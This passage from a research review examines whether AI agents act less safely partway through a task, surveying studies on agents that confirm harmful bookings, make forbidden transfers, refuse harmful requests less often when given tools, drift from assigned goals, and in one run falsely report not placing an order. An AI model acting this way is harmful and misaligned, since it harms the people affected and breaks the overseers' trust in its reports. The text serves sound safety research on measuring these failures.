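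Jo calls this instruction dilution, but the long prompt also told the model to lead with specifics, which encouraged it to answer before reasoning. In one trial it answered "walk" and then correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash. The result comes from a single question. A direct conflict between instructions may explain it better than the amount of text, and an experiment could separate the two explanations by adding the same number of lines, none of which conflict with the reasoning instruction.

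### Harm that appears only across screens

Agents can lose facts as well as rules. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with computer-use agents, which operate a browser from screenshots by clicking and typing. In one task, a colleague asks for a spa session for Mei Lin. One page says the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C, and another says Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. No page contains both facts or mentions a conflict, and the user's request is legitimate. The harm comes when the agent confirms the booking with the last click.

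The benchmark has 150 such conflicts, each in four scenarios that differ in where the fact about the person appears. Each scenario has five variants:

- Screens only: the two facts are on different pages, and nobody states the conflict.
- Benign twin: one fact changes so that the action is safe, for example a pool at 32 °C.
- Email warning: one sentence in the colleague's email gives both facts.
- Quoted warning: the user's instruction quotes that sentence from the colleague.
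- User warning: the same sentence is part of the user's own instruction.

The pages are otherwise identical in the four harmful variants. A server log records which pages the agent opened and what it confirmed, so the experiment doesn't use a judge model to determine whether harm occurred.

With the facts only on screen, ten general-purpose configurations of open-weight and other models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot confirmed the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. With the user warning, the range was 1.1% to 22.0%. These configurations completed 91.8% to 99.6% of the benign twins, so they were able to do the tasks. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI did harm in at most 3.6% of runs, but often completed fewer of the benign twins. Claude Opus 5.5 did no harm and completed 78.4% of the benign twins. GPT-6.1-sol at high effort did harm in 0.2% of runs and completed only 24.2%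 of the benign twins, mostly because it looped until it ran out of steps.

The agents had nearly always seen the relevant fact. All ten configurations opened the page with the fact about the person in at least 99.3% of runs, excluding one scenario type in which the fact was in an email that the task didn't require opening.

Zhou and colleagues then showed models the pages from each task together and asked whether to proceed or stop. Three "thinking" configurations, which reason in writing before they act, answered STOP on 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of the benign twins. Acting as agents, the same configurations carried out 18% to 51% of the harms, and they had answered STOP on 81% to 89% of the tasks where they did so. Their judgement still had some influence on their actions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for instance, did harm in 48% of the tasks where it had answered STOP and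 in 93% of those where it had answered PROCEED.

However, a review, like the direct questions to Mythos 5, differs from the agent's situation because all the facts are in view together and no job is under way.

### Asking at the final confirmation

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept the agent in the middle of its job. They replayed recorded runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash up to the review page, where the next click confirms the booking, and then split each run into two branches. In one branch the agent continued, and in the other it first had to say whether the action on the page should go ahead. All 3,094 replays reproduced the recorded sequence of pages.

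| | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in all runs, continuing → asked first | 92% → 86% | 76% → 64% |
| Fact on the current page: answers STOP | 29% | 45% |
| Fact on the current page: harm | 88% → 71% | 64% → 37% |
| Fact in an earlier email: answers STOP | 2–3% | 9–14% |
| Fact in an earlier email: harm | 93–94% → 92–94% | 81–82% → 77–78% |

Asking first lowered harm by 5 points without thinking and 12 points with thinking, and it lowered completion of the benign twins by less than 3 points. Nearly all the benefit came from tasks where the fact about the person was on the current page. The question had little effect when the agent had read the fact earlier in an email. The agent had already done the booking work in both cases, so commitment to that work doesn't explain the difference.

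But much of this probably happened because earlier information had been removed from the context, not because the agents' attention was spread over more text. The agents received only the current screenshot and the two before it, along with their own earlier replies and actions as text. An email they had read several steps earlier was no longer in the context, though they could reopen it and sometimes did.

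Deletion can't account for all the harm either. When the review page showed the fact about the person, the agent with thinking still confirmed in 64% of the branches that continued normally. However, to notice the conflict, the agent also needed the other fact, such as the water temperature, which was on an earlier page that may have been deleted too.

An earlier pilot with only three screens suggests that losing track of facts doesn't fully explain the harm. Three configurations did harm in 65% to 94% of runs when the two facts were on separate screens, and in 67% to 93% when both were on the same screen. Writing the conclusion on the screen lowered the rates to 25% to 71%. The pilot used only cases in which the model had recognised the danger when asked. These agents had little history to forget and had done little work that they could be committed to, so a simpler explanation is that they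 didn't check for the conflict unless something prompted them to.

### Where the warning appears

The same warning worked much better in the user's instruction than in an email on screen. The table gives harmful-action rates for two versions of the DeepSeek model, the later one called 1017.

| Variant | V4.1, no thinking | V4.1, thinking | 1017, no thinking | 1017, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
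| Screens only | 78.0% | 51.9% | 70.9% | 15.2% |
| Email warning | 58.3% | 16.4% | 54.7% | 7.4% |
| Quoted warning | 14.4% | 1.9% | 26.1% | 0.2% |
| User warning | 7.6% | 2.2% | 17.0% | 0.9% |

Quoting the colleague's warning in the user's instruction changes where the warning appears but not who gives it. Moving the sentence from the email to the instruction lowered harm by 7 to 44 points. Changing the speaker from the colleague to the user made a difference of at most 9 points. Zhou and colleagues note that a user who passes on a warning may also be signalling concern.

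The comparison between the email and instruction channels also changes how long the warning stays in the context. The email disappears when its screenshot is removed, whereas the instruction presumably remains throughout the run. Some of the apparent channel effect could therefore be due to the email's removal. Repeating the email's text in every screenshot, or keeping all the screenshots, would test this.

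Agents made even less use of ordinary limits shown on screen than of safety limits. For 47 of the conflicts, Zhou and colleagues replaced the safety limit with an ordinary one, such as a maximum price. When the limit appeared only on screen, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke it in 100% of runs without thinking and 93% with it, compared with harm rates of 82% and 53% on the matching safety tasks. Agents therefore fail to act on facts shown on screen in general, though somewhat less often when the facts concern safety.

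It is less clear whether a warning from the user helps more with safety limits than with budgets. When the agent ran without thinking, the warning lowered violations by 35 points more for safety limits than for budgets. With thinking, the difference was −3 points (95% interval −21 to 16). The agent often named the user's budget and then exceeded it anyway, so some of these violations probably occurred because the limit didn't seem firm rather than because the agent hadn't noticed it.

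Adding a one-sentence reminder to the system prompt reduced harm, but most of it remained. The reminder instructed the agent to check, before each action, whether anything on the current or earlier screens made the action unsafe. Harm fell from 78% to 56% without thinking and from 50% to 28% with thinking, while completion of the benign twins fell by 5 and 3 points, respectively. The user warning had cut harm to 2–8% for the same model. A general reminder can't supply facts that have left the context, so it can prompt a useful check only while those facts are visible.

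### Reasoning that states the conflict and then proceeds

In many harmful runs, the agent had stated the conflict at some point before confirming. This happened in 81% to 87% of harmful runs by the 1017 version with thinking, 62% of those by Qwen3.8-Max, and 50% of those by GLM-5.3-Flash. This looks like commitment, where the agent recognizes the conflict but continues because the task is nearly finished.

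The timing makes that reading doubtful. In one run, the agent was ordering a paraffin-based ointment for a man who smokes in bed, a combination that creates a fire risk. At step 2 it reasoned that it should not place the order. Three steps later it placed the order, yet its final message said it had not confirmed because of a serious safety concern. The harness did not send reasoning from earlier turns back to the model, so when the model confirmed the order, it could no longer see its own warning, and it probably could not see the email about the man's smoking either. Zhou and colleagues point out that written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what drives a model's actions.

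An agent that stated its judgement just before acting usually followed it. In the split runs with thinking, agents that had just answered STOP with the fact on the page went on to confirm in only 14 of 66 cases. Some of those 14 could reflect commitment, but they could also reflect a tendency to finish any task, whoever did the earlier steps.

Agents also stopped after doing much of the work if the user had warned them. They opened the item and the form, and stopped once the page confirmed the warning. None refused immediately after reading the instruction. In 63 of the 260 runs that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stopped with thinking turned off, it reached the review page first. So the work already done didn't prevent these agents from stopping, although an agent that expects a problem from the start may be less committed to finishing.

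*SEAM* suggests that missing facts and missing checks are a better explanation than commitment, at least for these agents and short tasks of 10 to 12 steps. It can't rule out commitment pull, because it has no fresh arm in which an agent sees the same review page and facts after someone else has done the booking work. A direct test would keep every screenshot and all the earlier reasoning in the context, and count only the runs in which the agent states the conflict at the confirming step. If agents still confirmed more often after their own steps than after someone else's, lost information would no longer be a good explanation.

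## Do the tools or the wording of the task explain the drop?

Tools and wording can cause a large drop in refusal before an agent has taken any steps. When Rodríguez and colleagues moved the same harmful requests from chat to a tool interface and told the models to act, refusal fell by 16 to 84 percentage points across eight models. None of these runs had a history, so commitment can't have contributed.

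The change of interface is a confound whenever the fresh request is a chat question and the mid-task request is a tool call. In the permissions task, suppose the model agrees to open the medical letters in 2% of chats, and grants access in 10% of fresh runs with the tool and 40% of mid-task runs. Comparing the mid-task runs with the chats gives a rise of 38 points, but 8 of those points come from the change of interface.

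### From a chat answer to a tool call

Rodríguez and colleagues took harmful requests from AgentHarm, kept the text of each one, and changed what surrounded it. They used five conditions:

- Chat: an ordinary assistant prompt, no tools, and an instruction to answer in prose.
- Agent framing: a system prompt describing an autonomous assistant that should act through its tools, but no actual tools. The answer is still in prose.
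- Tools shown: the tools for the task and seven general ones, with a system prompt that mentions tools but doesn't order their use. The answer is still in prose.
- Tools encouraged: the same, plus a sentence in the system prompt telling the model to use a tool call whenever one would do the job.
- Tool action: the same as "tools encouraged", except that the final instruction asks for tool calls instead of prose.

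The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, averaged over three wordings of the final instruction.

| Model | Chat | Agent framing | Tools shown | Tools encouraged | Tool action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
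| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |
| Mean | 92.2 | 94.3 | 76.5 | 68.9 | 53.0 |

Agent framing alone had little effect on refusal rates. The changes ranged from −2.4 to +8.2 points, and the two largest were increases. Once the models had the tools in their context, refusal rates fell for all eight models, even though the instruction was still to respond in prose.

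The size of each step in the drop is less certain than the total, because the scoring method changes partway through. A judge model scored the replies in the two conditions without tools. In the other three, a program checked for calls to the functions that the harmful task requires. If a model had the tools but followed the instruction to write prose, it could give harmful help without making a call, and the program would presumably miss it. The results would then understate the drop when tools appear and overstate the later drop when the instruction is to make calls.

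The chat baseline is also a poor measure of caution. In chat, the models refused 30% to 82% of the harmless versions of the tasks, often at least partly because they had no tools to carry them out. Gemma-4-12B refused 94% of the harmful requests and 82% of the harmless ones. The models rarely gave missing tools as their only reason for refusing a harmful request, but experiments with a chat arm still need to test harmless versions of the tasks in chat.

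The tools don't seem to stop the models from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. A pattern of internal activity that separated the two in chat also separated them when the models had tools, though usually less well. When this pattern was equally strong, the models refused less often with tools than without them.

Rodríguez and colleagues also compared refusal after a single exchange with refusal in full runs of several turns, where the task was harmful from the start. Refusal was higher in the longer runs for four models and lower for the other four. A strong pull from earlier steps should have lowered it more consistently. However, the two set-ups used different prompts and tools, and any run that ended in refusal counted as a refusal, whatever the agent had done before.

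### Arms that allow different kinds of harm

A text-only arm can't show how often a model would take a forbidden action, because no action is possible. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two models payment requests with and without a transfer tool. The policy capped each transfer at $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums. With the tool, the models attempted or completed forbidden transfers in up to 85% of runs, depending on the type of request. Without it, they could fail only by giving bad advice, which Llama 3.1 never did and Mistral 7B did in 2% to 18% of runs for three types of request. Forbidden transfers and bad advice are different outcomes, so the difference between their rates doesn't measure how much the tool changed a model's disposition to break the rule.

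*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared chat and tool versions of 384 harmful requests in five models. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call when the model had tools. The wording also changed, because the tool versions named particular tools.

This measure also counts changes in only one direction. The published rates imply that Qwen3-14B refused about 150 requests in chat but answered them with an unsafe call when it had tools. They also imply about 36 opposite cases, in which the model did not refuse in chat and made no unsafe call with tools. For Command R 7B, the corresponding numbers are about 25 and 110, so by this count tools did not make that model less safe overall.

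Some of those 110 requests may still have received a harmful written answer, which a count of calls would miss. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), Mistral-7B called a web tool for only 8% of harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer from memory in 65% of the runs where it made no call. Conversely, across seven models, about a third of the calls made for harmful requests came with a written refusal. An experiment should therefore record text and actions separately in every arm.

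### A control for every rewording

Wording can matter as much as tools, as with the consistency sentence in *History Anchors* and the user's warning in *SEAM*.

Nawal and colleagues kept the tool and the web address fixed and replaced parts of each harmful request with neutral phrases. Replacing the requested operation changed the rate of tool calls by 19 points on average, compared with 8 for replacing the topic. When the user asked only for a summary of the same page, the models called the tool at least 95% of the time, so inability can't explain the lower rates on harmful requests. But these edits changed the user's goal as well as the wording, so they can't isolate the effect of wording.

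*Same Intent, Different Actions* (Kim, 2026) compared three Qwen3 models with and without tools, using 52 pairs of harmful and harmless requests in Korean. Each request came in six forms: neutral, polite, indirect, citing a superior's authority, urgent, and with the user taking responsibility. Without tools, the models gave no unsafe answers, according to a scorer that searched for set phrases. With tools, all three broke safety rules most often when the request was urgent, in 5.8% of runs for the smallest model, 10.3% for the middle one and 15.4% for the largest.

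The urgent form also told the agent to leave procedural checks until later, and the authority form told it to skip them. Kim therefore rewrote both forms without these instructions and gave each its own control, a neutral opening of similar length. Kim ran each version three times per harmful request. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent took an unsafe action.

| Model | Original neutral form | Authority, rewritten | Authority control | Urgency, rewritten | Urgency control |
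|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.9 | 7.7 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 6.4 |

For Qwen3-32B, citing authority seems to add 4.5 points compared with the original neutral form, but only 0.6 compared with its own control. Most of the apparent effect could come from adding any opening sentence, or from chance, since the original rates come from a separate set of runs. The controls may also make the agent more careful, because they include a request to check procedures.

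The urgent form still produced more unsafe actions than its control in all three models, but none of these differences was significant. In each of the two smaller models, only three requests had different rates in the two versions. All three differed in the same direction, but that would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so the test couldn't have given a $p$ below 0.25. The information given to the agent about its environment also included a label naming the form of the request, which is a separate confound.

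Wording had a much larger effect on harmless tasks. Qwen3-8B completed 11.5% of them with neutral wording and 94.2% when the user took responsibility, so its 0% rate of harm with neutral wording may only mean that it did very little. Urgent wording gave Qwen3-32B both its highest rate of harm and its lowest completion rate on harmless tasks (29.5%), which a general increase in activity can't explain. To tell these cases apart, an experiment needs to include a matching harmless task with each wording.

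### "Commitment bias" in web retrieval

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) reports a "commitment bias" in agents that fetch web pages. Despite the name, the experiment measures something narrower than commitment pull. A judge model scored written answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance) in four conditions. The table gives the averages for eight open-weight models.

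| Condition | What the model receives | Mean harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | the harmful request, no page | 1.80 |
| Inline | the page's text and the harmful request, no tool | 2.47 |
| Agent | one message asking it to fetch the page and fulfil the harmful request | 2.66 |
| DEFER | a harmless request to fetch the page, then the harmful request in a second message | 2.44 |

Commitment bias is the 0.22-point gap between Agent and DEFER, which appeared in seven of the eight models. Nawal and colleagues attribute it to a model refusing less readily once it has acted on a harmful request by fetching the page. The comparison varies whether the fetch already served a harmful request, not who made it, since the model fetches the page itself in both conditions. DEFER is closer to the permissions task because its harmful request follows a harmless step, and it produced less harm than Agent.

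Splitting the request across two messages changes several things, and Nawal and colleagues consider four mechanisms that could lower the score:

- Less commitment: the model hasn't yet acted on the harmful request when it decides how to answer.
- Conversational framing: the task looks more like a conversation.
- An extra chance to refuse: the second turn gives the model another opportunity to decline.
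- Treatment of earlier content: the model gives a page less weight when it arrived in a previous turn.

The test covered six models and 296 requests, using the pages that most supported each request. On this set, DEFER scored 0.29 points below Agent.

To test whether the extra chance to refuse explains the drop, Nawal and colleagues put a short harmless exchange before the usual Agent message. This neutral pre-turn lowered the score by 0.10, about 35% of DEFER's drop, and the change was significant in only two of the six models. An extra turn therefore explains at most part of the average drop. The result is also evidence against conversational framing, since the neutral condition has two turns, as DEFER does. To rule out framing, however, they rely partly on a different comparison, between Agent and a version of Inline that formats the page as a tool result. Agent scored higher in eight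 of nine models, which helps exclude formatting as the explanation, but neither condition has a second turn, so the comparison can't test the effect of adding one.

The neutral pre-turn condition also restores the commitment, because the model again fetches the page in response to a harmful request. It scored 0.19 points above DEFER. The difference was significant in four models, while Granite-3.1-8B went significantly the other way. This reversal isn't independent evidence, however, because it is simply the part of the original drop that the extra turn left unexplained:

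$$\underbrace{-0.29}_{\text{DEFER}-\text{Agent}} = \underbrace{-0.10}_{\text{pre-turn}-\text{Agent}} + \underbrace{(-0.19)}_{\text{DEFER}-\text{pre-turn}}.$$

To test how models treat earlier content, Nawal and colleagues inserted unrelated questions between the fetch and the harmful request. One extra exchange lowered the score by a further 0.11 on average, and a second by only 0.02. They conclude that the page doesn't lose influence gradually as turns accumulate. But a model could still give a page less weight as soon as the turn ends, which would look the same as reduced commitment in these scores.

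In the last condition, the model first fetched an article about bicycles. The score fell 0.92 points below DEFER, and the drop was significant in all six models. The article had nothing to do with the harm, and the request no longer referred to it, so the drop mainly shows that relevant content matters. The average score was 1.74, compared with 1.80 for the same models in the main experiment's Control condition, so one harmless, unrelated tool call didn't make the models more compliant.

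Relevant harmless work had little effect in this study either. The average score was nearly the same whether the model had fetched the page in an earlier turn (DEFER) or received it in the prompt (Inline), although individual models differed by up to 0.3 points in either direction. This is a rough comparison because the tools and the number of turns also changed.

The order of the text is another possible cause of commitment bias. In Agent, the fetched page comes between the harmful request and the answer, whereas in DEFER the request comes last. A model may judge a request better when it has just read it, and the neutral pre-turn doesn't change this order. DEFER also raised accuracy on harmless trivia questions from 68.5% to 85.0%, which fits a general benefit from putting the request after the page. Repeating the harmful request after the fetch in the Agent condition would test this explanation.

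### Opposite effects of context and tool calls

Moving a request from a chat into a workflow adds a setting as well as tools, and the two can have opposite effects. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on conflicts in which it could keep an assigned goal only by doing harm, and presented the same conflicts in several ways.

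Placing 94 of these conflicts in fictional scenarios made the model more likely to refuse. The fitted shift was 7.5 in log-odds, which would cut the chance of a harmful choice from 50% to about 0.05% if the model was evenly split on the short version of a conflict. But many conflicts started far from an even split, and the average chance of a harmful choice with the scenario was still 37.5%.

In the same scenarios, the model chose the harmful action more often when it had to issue a tool call (73.8% of responses) than when it described its next step in a sentence (47.8%). The tool version also listed five tools, which may have drawn attention to the harmful option.

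The harmful-action rate fell when the model had to discover the conflict itself. In a simulated mailbox, the rate was 45.3% when the prompt gave the facts and said that only the harmful action would save the goal, 25.4% when the model had to work out the action itself, and 2.8% when it also had to find the facts in its messages. Caution explains little of the 2.8% rate, because 84% of those runs ended with neither the harmful action nor a refusal. Comparing it with the 73.8% for a single tool call would therefore make long workflows seem safer than these runs show.

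Another experiment by Jaipersaud and Creager comes closer to testing commitment. The model first chose between harm and refusal with a one-token answer, then received an instruction to act. When they replaced the model's answer with the harmful one, the model took the harmful action about 98% of the time, compared with about 3% after an inserted refusal. The inserted answer determined the next action almost every time, even though the model hadn't produced it. However, that answer states the decision being measured, much like the waiting harmful call in RogueHandoff. The experiment has no arm in which someone else gives the same answer, so it can't separate commitment from following the stated choice.

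### Making the two arms match

A matched pair uses the same tools, system prompt and final request in both arms, so the request has to make sense in both. "Continue" wouldn't work, because the fresh agent has nothing to continue.

Using the same wording in both arms may still favour one of them. For example, "Give them access to this one too" sounds natural after four steps but odd at the start. The experimenter should write several versions of the request that make sense in both places, run every version in both arms, and report the difference between the arms for each version.

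A chat arm can still measure the effect of the interface. To measure the effect of history, both arms must have the same interface, tools and wording of the final request.

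## What happens when the agent's earlier turns are removed or rewritten?

Removing or rewriting a model's earlier replies changes what it does next, but not in a consistent direction. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". About half of the failed tasks became successes, and 15% of the successes became failures. Like most experiments of this kind, theirs measured task success, not harm.

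A history edit changes or removes the agent's earlier turns but keeps the user's turns and the final request the same. For example, an edit might replace the agent's steps with padding.

### Five edits to one record

At step five of the permissions task, the record contains the user's request to tidy the drive, four turns by the agent, and the request to open the folder of medical letters. Each agent turn has a short message and a tool call, followed by a result. The four results are a list of folders, three closed accounts, a merged group with two hundred members, and that group's new access to the finished reports.

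| Edit | What replaces the four turns | What the agent no longer sees | What it still sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | nothing | its messages and calls, and usually the results | the user's turns |
| Neutralise | "Acknowledged", four times | the content of its messages and calls | four nearly empty turns of its own |
| Shorten | one sentence saying that it closed accounts, merged groups and opened the reports | its wording, its reasoning and most of the length | the main facts, and that it did the work |
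| Reorder | the same turns, with the account closures last | a grant of access as the latest step | every step and every fact |
| Replace | four turns from a run that asked the user before each change | its habit of acting without asking | a full history of similar length |

Tool results complicate deletion and neutralisation. A result normally has to follow a call, so an experimenter who deletes the merge call must either delete its result, which contains the group's size, or move that result into a user message. Reordering is also limited, because the agent can't give access to a group before creating it.

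Shortening earlier replies may do little damage in ordinary chat. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced earlier replies in real conversations with one-sentence summaries, or kept only the latest exchange. The new replies were often as good as those written with the full history, and used about an eighth of the context. One reason is that 36.4% of the users' messages made sense on their own. An agent's steps probably depend more on what came before than chat messages do.

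### Replacing every reply with "Acknowledged"

Li and colleagues gave five models 627 tasks of six kinds, including writing code, querying databases and choosing function calls. The user revealed each task's requirements over several messages, and the model replied to each one. Li and colleagues then replayed the user messages, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. All the requirements were in the user's messages, so the edit removed none of them. The same edit to an agent's history could easily remove facts that the agent had looked up.

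The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7 on a scale from 0 to 100 across 2,973 conversations. The effect varied widely by task and model.

| Conversations | Change in score (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +2.7 | 1.3 to 4.1 |
| Function calls | +22.3 | 18.1 to 26.5 |
| Database queries | +3.6 | −0.7 to 8.0 |
| Code | −13.3 | −18.0 to −8.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, all tasks | −14.9 | −18.6 to −11.1 |

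The other four models improved on average, and the remaining three kinds of task changed little. Scores on function calls, the task closest to an agent's work, rose for all five models. A model that chose a call before it knew all the requirements may have repeated the mistake later, either by copying the call or by sticking to its choice. In the coding tasks, the earlier replies probably contained drafts the model could build on.

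The models' own replies explain only a small part of why they do worse in long conversations. The five models scored about 19 points lower on average when the requirements came in pieces rather than all at once, and neutralising the replies recovered less than 3 of those points.

Many changes also cancel out in the average, as induced and suppressed pairs do. Of the 1,924 answers that passed or failed, 303 went from fail to pass and 195 from pass to fail. About a quarter of the answers changed, for a net gain of 5.6 points.

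"Acknowledged" is much shorter than most replies, so Li and colleagues also tested a version that repeated the word until it matched the length of the original reply. Before seeing any results from this version, they chose 300 conversations, of which 264 gave valid results. In this sample, the short replacement raised scores by 6.9 points and the length-matched one by 6.8. Length therefore seems to matter little on average, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.9 to 3.5 points, which does not rule out an effect half as large as the main one. They also matched length by words rather than tokens, and the token counts for Qwen3-14B differed substantially.

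All these figures compare a new answer with an old one, so some of the change could come from generating the answer again. To check, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-14B rewrite its final answer in 40 conversations with the history unchanged, a control that serves the same purpose as Canale and Soulis's placebo. The short and length-matched edits beat the unedited rerun by 35.8 and 36.7 points, so regeneration alone can't explain the gains. But the sample came from conversations that had gone badly, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Li and colleagues caution that their results aren't direct evidence about safety.

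### Editing one reply at a time

Because neutralising the whole history can't show which reply mattered, Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when given all the requirements at once. They replaced each earlier reply in turn, letting the model rewrite everything after it. On average, 31.5% of the replacements in a conversation improved the final score, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% lowered it.

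At least one edit helped in 63.7% of the conversations, but this figure partly reflects the number of attempts, since each conversation had about six replies to edit. If each edit had an independent 15% chance of improving the score by luck, at least one would do so in 62% of conversations. Luck played some role, because the models' answers varied even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness. When Li and colleagues ran 60 of the edits with the largest effects three times each, only 43 gave the same kind of result every time.

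The comparison with unedited reruns is again more reliable. In the 40 Qwen3-14B conversations, editing one reply raised the score an average of 8.5 points more than rerunning the same part without an edit (95% interval 2.7 to 15.4).

The distance between the edited reply and the final request made almost no difference, so an agent's latest step may not be the most influential. In the permissions task, editing one turn at a time could show whether granting access to the finished reports matters more than closing the accounts.

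### Repeated tokens and random replies

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, edited agents' histories to study goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from the goal in its system prompt. Their agents managed a simulated share portfolio with the goal of reducing emissions. The system prompt told them to pursue profit for a while, as a means to that goal, and then to switch back to reducing emissions. A drift score from 0 to 1 measured how far an agent failed to buy low-emission shares or to sell the others. Agents generally drifted more after a longer profit phase, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64 trading quarters and more than 90,000 tokens.

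Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit phase in two ways:

- One user message repeated a single token until it was as long as the original phase. Drift was much lower than with the real history, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell.
- Random sentences replaced the agent's messages, its tool calls and the tool results, while the user's messages stayed. Drift rose as the number of random replies grew.

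Arike and colleagues concluded that agents drift mainly because they match patterns in the context, rather than because the system prompt is far away. The repeated-token result is good evidence that distance alone isn't enough to cause drift. The random-reply result is harder to interpret, because an agent that copies random sentences makes no trades and so gets the maximum drift score without having adopted the wrong goal. Running the same random history without any conflict between goals would show how often the agent just stops working. Arike and colleagues call the random-reply result "only suggestive", since most correlations between drift after random replies and drift after real ones weren't significant.

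They also swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's run than when it continued its own. Sonnet drifted more after GPT-4o mini's run than after its own, and it failed to invest in line with its goal, a failure that never occurred in 240 runs with its own history. If having produced the earlier steps itself were the main influence on drift, Sonnet should have drifted more after its own run. However, most of the differences weren't significant, and the two histories differed in how well they kept the original goal in view.

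### Shorter histories in the same situation

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, describe a similar tendency to imitate earlier replies, which they call conversational inertia. At the same point in a run, they had a model choose one action after reading the full history and another after reading only the recent rounds, so the state of the environment was identical for both choices.

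The researchers trained models to prefer the action chosen with the shorter history, rather than scoring the two actions against each other. After this training, Qwen3-8B's average score with the full history rose from 54.4 to 59.0 on eight game, web and household tasks, while Llama-3.1-8B's barely changed, from 48.3 to 47.9.

Shortening the history during whole runs, without this training, had a larger effect.

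| Model | Full history | Six latest rounds | Periodic clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

Periodic clearing let the history grow to twelve rounds, then cut it to the latest one. Qwen3-8B scored 68.8 with a summary of the deleted rounds, nearly the same as without one, so the lost information seems to have mattered little in these tasks.

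The models' attention is consistent with copying. When a model wrote the tenth token of a reply, for example, it attended strongly to tokens near the tenth position in its earlier replies. As the history grew longer, the model attended more to its own replies, while its attention to the user's messages stayed fairly steady. But cutting whole rounds removes user and environment messages along with the agent's replies, and shortens the context. Neutralising only the replies would be a better test of Wan and colleagues' explanation.

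### Taking over a weaker agent's run

Models that keep to their goal in their own runs may abandon it after reading a run in which the agent has already drifted. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in the share-trading simulation. The goal in the system prompt was now to maximize profit, and stakeholders sent messages pressing the agent to protect the environment. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models showed almost no drift.

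Menon and colleagues then gave each newer model one 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had it continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally increased it. Models that reason before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

Some of this drift may come from the portfolio rather than the history, because the new agent inherits shares it must sell as well as a record of someone buying them. In a related test with a planned change of goal, many models invested new money correctly but kept the old shares. The instructions also mattered, since GPT-5-mini returned fully to its goal only when the system prompt stated that the budget included shares already held. Giving a model the same portfolio without the history would show how much drift the history adds.

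The results were different in a simulated emergency room, where the system prompt told agents to rank insured patients first. Patient deaths and messages from the administration pressed them to put the sickest first. When models took over from a GPT-4o-mini run under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift. Menon and colleagues suggest three reasons: sorting a queue is simpler than trading, the runs had different lengths, and the models may have preferences about the goals themselves. A queue may also be easier to correct than a portfolio.

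Drift isn't the same as harm in either environment. In the emergency room, an agent drifts by treating the sickest patients first and recovers by going back to favouring the insured.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether models stick to a goal they have pursued themselves. Each model sought profit for 15 steps. The experimenters then rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions but left the model's own turns in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the reasoning version of Sonnet mostly did too. The standard Gemini model therefore gave up a goal it had pursued itself, although it had adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift. Commitment to its own steps would produce the opposite pattern, but the rewritten prompt stated the new goal outright, and no condition gave the model the same 15 steps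 from another agent.

### The same question after a refusal or an answer

The studies so far measure success or adherence to a goal. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, also measured refusal, in simulated conversations made of separate questions. Their measure of carry-over is equivalent to

$$P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{refused last time}) - P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{answered last time}).$$

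Carry-over is zero if the previous reply makes no difference. The study applied the same measure to hallucination, here any wrong answer to a factual question, and to sycophancy, which concerns how a model responds to a user's stated belief. The table gives carry-over in percentage points. The first two result columns are averages over three models, and the last is for Llama-3.1-8B alone.

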